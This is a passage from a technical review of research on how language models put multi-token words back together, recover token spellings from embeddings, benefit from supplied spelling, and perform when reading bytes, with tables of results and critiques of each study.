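The researchers copied components from the successful run into the failed one and measured how similar the result became to the successful word, such as "poor":

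gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

For pairs with the same last token, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since Busigin and Pinter count from 0) raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, closing 53% of the gap to the successful split's 0.91. For pairs with the same first token, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of layer 1's feed-forward network closed 53%. Attention thus brings in information about the first token, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one.

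The controls support this reading. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. The same experiment on ordinary word pairs, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed 6.2%, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The attention patch also increased how often the model's next token matched the one for the intact successful word, from 3.5% to 27.6%.

Three attention heads account for most of the attention effect. Their output points only very slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, so they provide only partial information about the word.

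Busigin and Pinter also argue against Kaplan and colleagues' suggestion that the feed-forward network looks words up in a store. When they scaled the network's output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This doesn't rule out a lookup, because halving a stored vector for "poor" after retrieving it would also give a half-strength result. Testing for a lookup would require varying the network's input gradually and checking whether its output jumps.

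The two studies also report different timings, but these need not conflict because the studies measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues' matches peak in layer 15, while in Busigin and Pinter's tests the hidden state after layer 2 already closes 80% of the gap. A hidden state can contain everything the later layers need to complete the word well before it resembles the word's embedding.

Longer words take more layers. For six-token words, Llama 2 reaches the 80% mark in layer 6. The middle tokens help pass information along. In pairs such as ant·ic·ipa·tion and part·ic·ipa·tion, only the first token differs, yet replacing the middle tokens' hidden states with those from the failed run lowers canonicity at the last token. The largest drop was 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words.

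### Twelve models and three ways to encode position

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but they took much longer in some. How long they took varied with how the model represents the order of tokens. Models with learned positions learn a vector for each position in the text and add it to the embedding of the token there. Rotary encoding takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates each by an angle that depends on its position, so that the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, which BLOOM uses, lowers attention scores in proportion to that distance.

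The table gives the layer at which the hidden state first closes 80% of the gap:

| Position encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize the ranges as 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions. They suspect that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the previous token in one step, whereas a model with learned positions must first compute which token is adjacent. They haven't tested this explanation.

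Size doesn't explain the difference. OPT-6.7B, which has learned positions, doesn't reach the mark for two-token words until layer 10, while the similarly large Pythia-6.9B, which has rotary encoding, reaches it in layer 3. But these models also differ in tokenizer and training data, and all five models with learned positions use GPT-2's tokenizer. GPT-J is the best evidence against the tokenizer as the cause, because it combines that tokenizer with rotary encoding and reaches the mark in layer 1. Training two models that differ only in position encoding would be a firmer test.

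### Predicting whether a word will come together

If the early layers largely decide the outcome, a probe should predict the outcome from those layers. Busigin and Pinter took the 20% of splits with the highest canonicity and the 20% with the lowest, and used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a direction. They scored this direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success lies further along it than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

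In layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words, and a probe trained and tested on words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. The direction learned from isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences. These tests left out the middle 60% of splits, which made the task easier than predicting success for an arbitrary word.

The probe might also use the final token as a shortcut. If splits that end in a lone d or n usually fail, the probe could predict failure by recognizing those tokens, without detecting anything about how the model assembled the word. The researchers kept different splits of the same word together, but they don't mention holding out final tokens. A baseline that predicts success from the final token alone would show how much this shortcut contributes.

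All of these experiments use words that the tokenizer would normally keep whole, because canonicity requires a single-token version for comparison. It is unknown whether rare words and names, which always consist of several tokens, go through the same two steps.

### Reading the first step from the weights

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first attention layer of GPT-2 without running any text through it. In GPT-2, the input at position *i* is the sum of a token embedding *e*ᵢ and a position vector *p*ᵢ. An attention head compares two inputs by multiplying them with a matrix *W*, and a fixed vector *b* adds a preference that depends only on the earlier token. Apart from a rescaling of the inputs, the attention score from position *i* to position *j* therefore splits into six terms:

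score = *e*ᵢ*We*ⱼ + *p*ᵢ*Wp*ⱼ + *p*ᵢ*We*ⱼ + *e*ᵢ*Wp*ⱼ + *be*ⱼ + *bp*ⱼ

The first term depends only on the two tokens, so it can be computed for every pair in the vocabulary. For the token "iens", head 7 gives the highest values in the vocabulary to " sap" and "Al", which complete " sapiens" and "Aliens". Compared with counts of neighbouring tokens in web text, this head's values have an average AUROC of 0.88. Some other heads do no better than chance, and head 1 mostly favours a second copy of the same token. The two terms that contain only positions, *p*ᵢ*Wp*ⱼ and *bp*ⱼ, favour nearby tokens. Together, these three terms direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word.

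Kamoda and colleagues analyzed only the smallest GPT-2, and attention to the right token is only the first step in assembling a word. In the larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the hidden state after layer 1 closes just 2.3% of the gap, so most of the assembly must happen in later layers.

### Words fed in letter by letter

Splitting ordinary text into single letters puts detokenization to a much harder test. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three chat models 20 benchmarks in this form, and also with each token split into random smaller ones. The models had seen almost no text like this in training, but they kept much of their usual performance:

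| Model | Score retained, random splits | Score retained, single letters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages overstate how much performance the weaker models retained because they don't subtract the score expected from guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, OLMo 2's score fell from 77.0% to 32.4%. The model retained 42% of its original score but did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

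The models seem to recognize unusually split words but take them for misspellings. Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated such words over 90% of the time, both before and after it was trained to follow instructions. But when Zheng and colleagues showed both versions a misspelled word and an unusually split one and asked which was misspelled, their accuracy was close to chance. This may explain why models without instruction training answered questions split into single letters with text like "I aam glade tio hear". They continued in what looked like the same style, whereas chat models learn to answer fluently however the question is written.

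Splitting words into separate letters doesn't reliably help models, even with questions about letters. It raised Llama 3.1's accuracy at counting a word's most common letter from 66.5% to 73.5%, but lowered its accuracy on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, from 68.0% to 52.7%. The improvement in counting contrasts with Xu and Ma's finding that forced splitting didn't help.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the original tokens inside models that receive single letters. At each letter, they listed the five vocabulary entries whose embeddings best matched the hidden state. They counted a token as recovered if it appeared on any of these lists. The results for ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions, were as follows:

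| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single letters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Qwen loses the least accuracy even though the researchers recovered the fewest tokens from it. Its hidden states may represent words in a form that doesn't resemble their embeddings, in which case the recovery score would be too low. Within a model family, the researchers recovered more tokens from the early layers of larger models, which also performed better with single letters.

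Two interventions tested whether the models need the recovered words. In the first, Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction from the hidden states at its letters. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started late. Exact erasure requires dividing by ‖*w*‖², where *w* is the word's row of the unembedding matrix, but they left out this division. Unless they first scaled the rows to length 1, they would have subtracted 2.25 times the component for a row of length 1.5, which reverses the component instead of removing it. They also don't describe a control with random directions.

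The second intervention prevented the letters of a word from attending to each other. This also lowered accuracy, mainly in the early layers, and blocking this attention in just the first five layers reduced the number of recovered tokens. In one example, the model received "What is the capital of France?" letter by letter and gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. With attention blocked only among the letters of "France", "Paris" fell to 0.18, followed by "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The top answers were still capitals, but the model no longer clearly favored the capital of France, so the edit had disrupted the word "France" without damaging the rest of the sentence.

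### Words without a row

Models build many of their words in their layers, so the embedding matrix gives an incomplete picture of their vocabulary. Word-level patterns in the matrix, such as Miyashita's clusters of plural nouns and adverbs, cover only single-token words. Land and Meister found that cl100k has no single token for well over half of the most frequent English words, so those words can't appear in any such cluster.

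The rows of a word's pieces are a poor substitute for the missing row. Kaplan and colleagues added multi-token words to Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in two ways. One used the average of the rows of the word's tokens, and the other used the hidden state from which the model could first repeat the word, converted into a new row. In both cases, they briefly trained a correction to the new rows and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly:

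| Text | Original vocabulary | New rows from averages | New rows from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The rows built from hidden states nearly preserved the model's accuracy and shortened the texts by 10.5% to 14.5%. The averages failed most clearly in Arabic, where Llama 2's mostly English vocabulary splits words into many small pieces.

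## Recovering a token's spelling and supplying it in advance

Most of the letter probes described so far predict one fact about a token, such as whether it contains an r or which letter comes third. A year before Kaushal and Mahowald's study, Itzhak and Levy (2021) set a harder test in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, where the probe has to spell the whole token from its embedding alone. They also gave a model the spelling of its tokens before training began, but this made almost no difference. A study from January 2026 supplied spelling in another way and did find a benefit.

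### A probe that spells

The probe, called SpellingBee, is a small character-level language model. Its first input is the token's embedding, and it then writes one character at a time. For "cats", training raises these probabilities:

*P*(c | embedding), *P*(a | embedding, c), *P*(t | embedding, c, a), *P*(s | embedding, c, a, t)

When tested, Itzhak and Levy's probe, unlike Hiraoka and Inui's, predicts each letter using the letters it has already written, as a language model does. It can therefore guess letters from general spelling patterns when the embedding doesn't provide them, so Itzhak and Levy used the same probe on random vectors as a baseline.

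For each test they drew 1,000 tokens at random from the vocabulary and trained the probe on 32,000 others. They repeated the test with two filters to avoid training the probe on close relatives of the test tokens, such as "dog" when the test token is "dogs". The similarity filter removes from the training data the 20 tokens whose embeddings are closest to each test token. The lemma filter also removes every token with the same dictionary form as a test token. The results are averages over ten random splits.

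The strict score is the percentage of tokens spelled exactly right. The partial score, chrF, measures how many runs of letters the probe's spelling shares with the correct one. For example, when the probe wrote "Redd" for "Reed", three of the four single letters and two of the three adjacent pairs matched, but no run of three letters did.

| Model | Exact, no filter | Exact, similarity filter | Exact, lemma filter | Partial, no filter | Partial, lemma filter |
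|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 27.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 44.7 | 32.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 31.8% | 18.2% | 17.7% | 48.7 | 34.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 32.9% | 17.9% | 16.5% | 51.6 | 35.2 |
| AraBERT-Large (Arabic) | 40.9% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 62.3 | 43.9 |

With random vectors, the probe spelled no tokens correctly and had a partial score of 7.0. So the embeddings contain a good deal of spelling information, although the filters roughly halve the exact scores. The Arabic scores may be higher because knowing the letters helps a model with Arabic word forms, or just because AraBERT's tokens are shorter.

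A probe can get most letters right and still spell only 18% of tokens exactly. If it wrote each letter correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it would spell 0.75⁶, or about 18%, of six-letter tokens without a mistake. Many of the probe's errors were near misses, such as " breach" for " break", though it also wrote " mosump" for " summit". With the similarity filter, it spelled hardly any tokens of six or more characters correctly. It did better on frequent tokens than on rare ones, whereas Kaushal and Mahowald found slightly better results on rare ones. Frequent tokens also tend to be short, and Itzhak and Levy couldn't tell whether frequency or length mattered more.

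Low scores should be read cautiously. CharacterBERT computes each word's embedding from its characters, yet in a test on whole words with the similarity filter, the probe correctly spelled only 12.9% of its words, compared with 9.6% for RoBERTa-Base and 1.6% for GloVe. Either CharacterBERT's computation discards much of the spelling, or its embeddings contain it in a form the probe can't easily extract.

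### Spelling as a starting point

In the second experiment, Itzhak and Levy trained SpellingBee together with a new set of randomly initialized embeddings until the embeddings encoded the spelling of the vocabulary. A newly trained probe could then spell 93.5% of held-out tokens from these embeddings. They copied the embeddings into an untrained RoBERTa-Large, which has about 350 million parameters, and trained the model on English Wikipedia for 24 hours, or about 16,000 steps. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical model that started with random embeddings.

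RoBERTa is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Itzhak and Levy compared the two models by their loss on validation text, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. After only 1,000 training steps, the losses never differed by more than 0.01. Itzhak and Levy infer that a model can quickly learn all the spelling it needs from ordinary token sequences.

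The result also fits other explanations. Spelling may not help the model much when it fills in hidden tokens, or training may have overwritten the spelling before the layers learned to use it. The loss alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Itzhak and Levy don't report probing the embeddings again after training, and they didn't test either model on spelling tasks.

### Spelling as a permanent input

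*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, by Markus Rabe, Judith Clymo and Zheren Dong, keeps the spelling in the input throughout training and use. The model learns one vector for each of the 256 possible bytes, in addition to the ordinary embedding of each token *t*. It looks up the vectors of the token's first 16 bytes, filling shorter tokens up with null bytes, and combines them as follows:

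*e*chars(*t*) = (1/α) Σᵢ rotate(*e*(*b*ᵢ), *i*), for *i* = 1 to 16

*e*bee(*t*) = (*e*tok(*t*) + *e*chars(*t*)) / 2

Here *b*ᵢ is the byte at position *i*. The rotation is the rotary encoding described in the previous section, applied to positions within the token. The constant α scales the sum so that it is typically about as long as an ordinary token embedding.

For the token "cat", suppose each position adds a quarter turn anticlockwise, α is 2, and the null byte's vector is zero:

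| Byte | Vector | Position | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | (4, 0) | 1 | (0, 4) |
| a | (2, 0) | 2 | (−2, 0) |
| t | (0, 2) | 3 | (2, 0) |

The rotated vectors add up to (0, 4), and dividing by α gives (0, 2). If the ordinary embedding of "cat" is (3, 0), the model receives the average, (1.5, 1). For "act", the same bytes in a different order give (−1, 1) instead of (0, 2). Without the rotation, both words would produce the same sum.

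All tokens are built from the same set of bytes, so whatever the model learns about the vector for c applies to every token that contains a c. This could save the model from learning some of the same information repeatedly. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, has 22 different tokens for variants of "strawberry" that differ in capitalization and in the character before the word.

Rabe and colleagues trained GPT-style models of 44 to 816 million parameters on SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly English text, using 20 tokens per parameter. They trained the models in pairs, one with the spelling and one without, on the same text in the same order. They tuned the learning rates on the models without the spelling, which if anything gave those models an advantage.

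In the largest models, supplying the spelling lowered the loss on test text from 2.912 to 2.897, which means the probability of the correct token rose by about 1.5% on average. Rabe and colleagues estimate that an ordinary model would need about 8% more computation to match this improvement. This advantage stayed roughly constant as the models grew.

On words of 4 to 10 letters, the largest model's accuracy changed as follows:

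| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse the word | 0% | 0% |

The gain in counting is large, but both scores are poor, and always answering "1" might score higher. When asked to reverse a word, both models wrote it forwards.

The model with spelling also did better on 16 of 19 general benchmarks. It scored 71.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, compared with 67.6% for the ordinary model, and 53.9% on ARC-Easy, compared with 51.7%. Several other gains mean little because both models scored close to zero or to the level expected from guessing. The largest gain, from 13.1% to 29.8% on a Korean test with four options per question, is mostly due to the ordinary model scoring well below the 25% expected from guessing.

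### How much of the gain is spelling

To find out which part of the design helps, Rabe and colleagues retrained the largest model with one change at a time.

| Input to the model | Test loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token embeddings | 2.912 | – |
| Full spelling bee embeddings | 2.897 | −0.015 |
| Bytes without their positions | 2.899 | −0.013 |
| Spelling of a randomly chosen token | 2.901 | −0.011 |
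| First character only | 2.907 | −0.005 |
| One vector shared by all tokens | 2.912 | 0 |
| Spelling without a token embedding | 2.915 | +0.003 |

Giving tokens the wrong spelling preserved almost three quarters of the improvement and helped more than giving them their correct first letter. Correct spelling may therefore lower the loss by only about 0.004. Rabe and colleagues call the result surprising but don't explain it. Perhaps any fixed code built from shared vectors helps with rare tokens, because their own embeddings get little training while the byte vectors get a lot. A single vector shared by all tokens didn't help, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because such a vector can't distinguish one token from another.

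The researchers report only the loss for these versions, so we don't know whether the wrong spellings would also improve scores on the general benchmarks. The gains in counting and naming letters presumably require correct spellings.

The model in the last row has no token embeddings, which reduces its parameters from 918 million to 764 million, yet it does almost as well as the ordinary one. Its layers can evidently identify each token from its letters.

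### Why the two studies disagree

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Itzhak and Levy found no difference in loss above 0.01, and Rabe and colleagues found one of 0.015 in their largest model. Losses from masked and next-token prediction aren't on the same scale, but Itzhak and Levy could have seen a gain nearly that large and still called the loss curves practically identical. They also didn't test spelling, where the newer method showed its clearest benefit.

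Spelling supplied at the start only sets each embedding's initial value, which training can then change, while spelling supplied permanently stays in the input even if the layers learn to ignore it. If models without permanent input simply caught up over time, its advantage should shrink with more training. For a 106-million-parameter model, the advantage was 0.025 after the usual amount of text and still 0.021 after ten times as much. But the remaining advantage may be the part of the gain that doesn't depend on correct spelling.

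The type of model could also matter. In *Mask and You Shall Receive*, Edman and Fraser (2025) gave a small masked model a permanent input that lists which other vocabulary entries occur inside each token, such as "ing" in " doing". The model's average on general tests hardly changed and its grammar scores fell by two to four points, but it improved by 9 to 28 points at turning made-up adjectives into nouns, such as "wugable" into "wugability". Permanent input therefore doesn't guarantee a general benefit, at least in a small masked model, and whether it appears to help depends heavily on the test.

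None of these experiments separates the explanations. That would require training the same model on the same text with random embeddings, with spelling supplied only at the start, and with spelling supplied permanently, then repeating the last two with shuffled spellings. Rabe and colleagues also haven't tried adding spelling to a model that has already been trained.

Supplying spelling could clearly improve results on spelling tasks even if ordinary embeddings already contain the letters, because the layers may not have learned to use them and the supplied spelling is in a simpler form. Larger models such as Llama 3 8B learn to spell most of their tokens from ordinary embeddings, so any gain may partly reflect how little training the small models had. One could check whether missing letters explain the gain by probing the ordinary embeddings and testing whether supplied spelling helps most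 with the tokens whose letters the probe can't recover.

### Models that read bytes

A more radical solution is to drop the token vocabulary and let the model read bytes. Each English letter then has its own position in the input sequence, but the sequence becomes over four times as long. Many designs save computation by grouping the bytes into words or similar units for most of their layers.

Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, compared these options in 24-layer models trained from scratch on the same 4 billion words. They then trained each model on 500 examples of each kind of task in CUTE, the benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, once with the examples alone and once with them mixed into ordinary text as 1% of the total.

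| Model | CUTE, examples alone | CUTE, examples in ordinary text | Training speed | Speed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in all layers | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Bytes in 6 layers, alternating with word layers | 91.8% | 44.3% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Bytes in the first and last 5 layers, words between | 92.0% | 17.8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary tokens | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The pure byte model is by far the best at these tasks, but it takes about three times as long to train, and the token model might narrow the gap if it were trained with the same amount of computation. *Byte Language Models* (2026) finds that token models predict text better when both kinds get the same training computation, while byte models predict it better when both have the same number of parameters.

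A test on 12-layer models indicates why bytes help. When ten of the layers worked on whole words, the model scored 0% after training on the examples alone. Letting attention in those layers work on bytes raised the score to 64.0%, while doing the same for the feed-forward networks raised it only to 1.4%. The model apparently needs to compare letters at separate positions, which a single token embedding doesn't allow even if it contains the full spelling. This may also be why supplied spelling didn't help with reversing words.

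Converting an existing model takes less compute than starting over. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 into a model that reads bytes but groups them into token-like units. The main stage of the conversion took 39.3 billion tokens of training. The model's CUTE score rose from 56.9% to 78.6%, but the training text included exercises in the style of CUTE, and an Olmo 3 that kept its tokens and trained on the same text reached 72.9%. Reading bytes therefore accounts for about 6 of the 22 points. The new model generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for the original.

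In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B to read bytes without grouping them. This raised its CUTE score from 75.2% to 84.0% when it answered without written reasoning. The converted model produces Chinese text at about a quarter of the original speed. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from reading bytes, because the training included dictionaries of Chinese characters and words, and the main results compare the converted model only with the original.

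Access to the letters doesn't guarantee that a model can work with them. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared a model that reads bytes with a token model that has 7.5 billion parameters. The byte model spelled words correctly 97.3% of the time and the token model 91.5%. When asked to swap two letters in a word, the byte model was right 1.9% of the time and the token model 1.6%.
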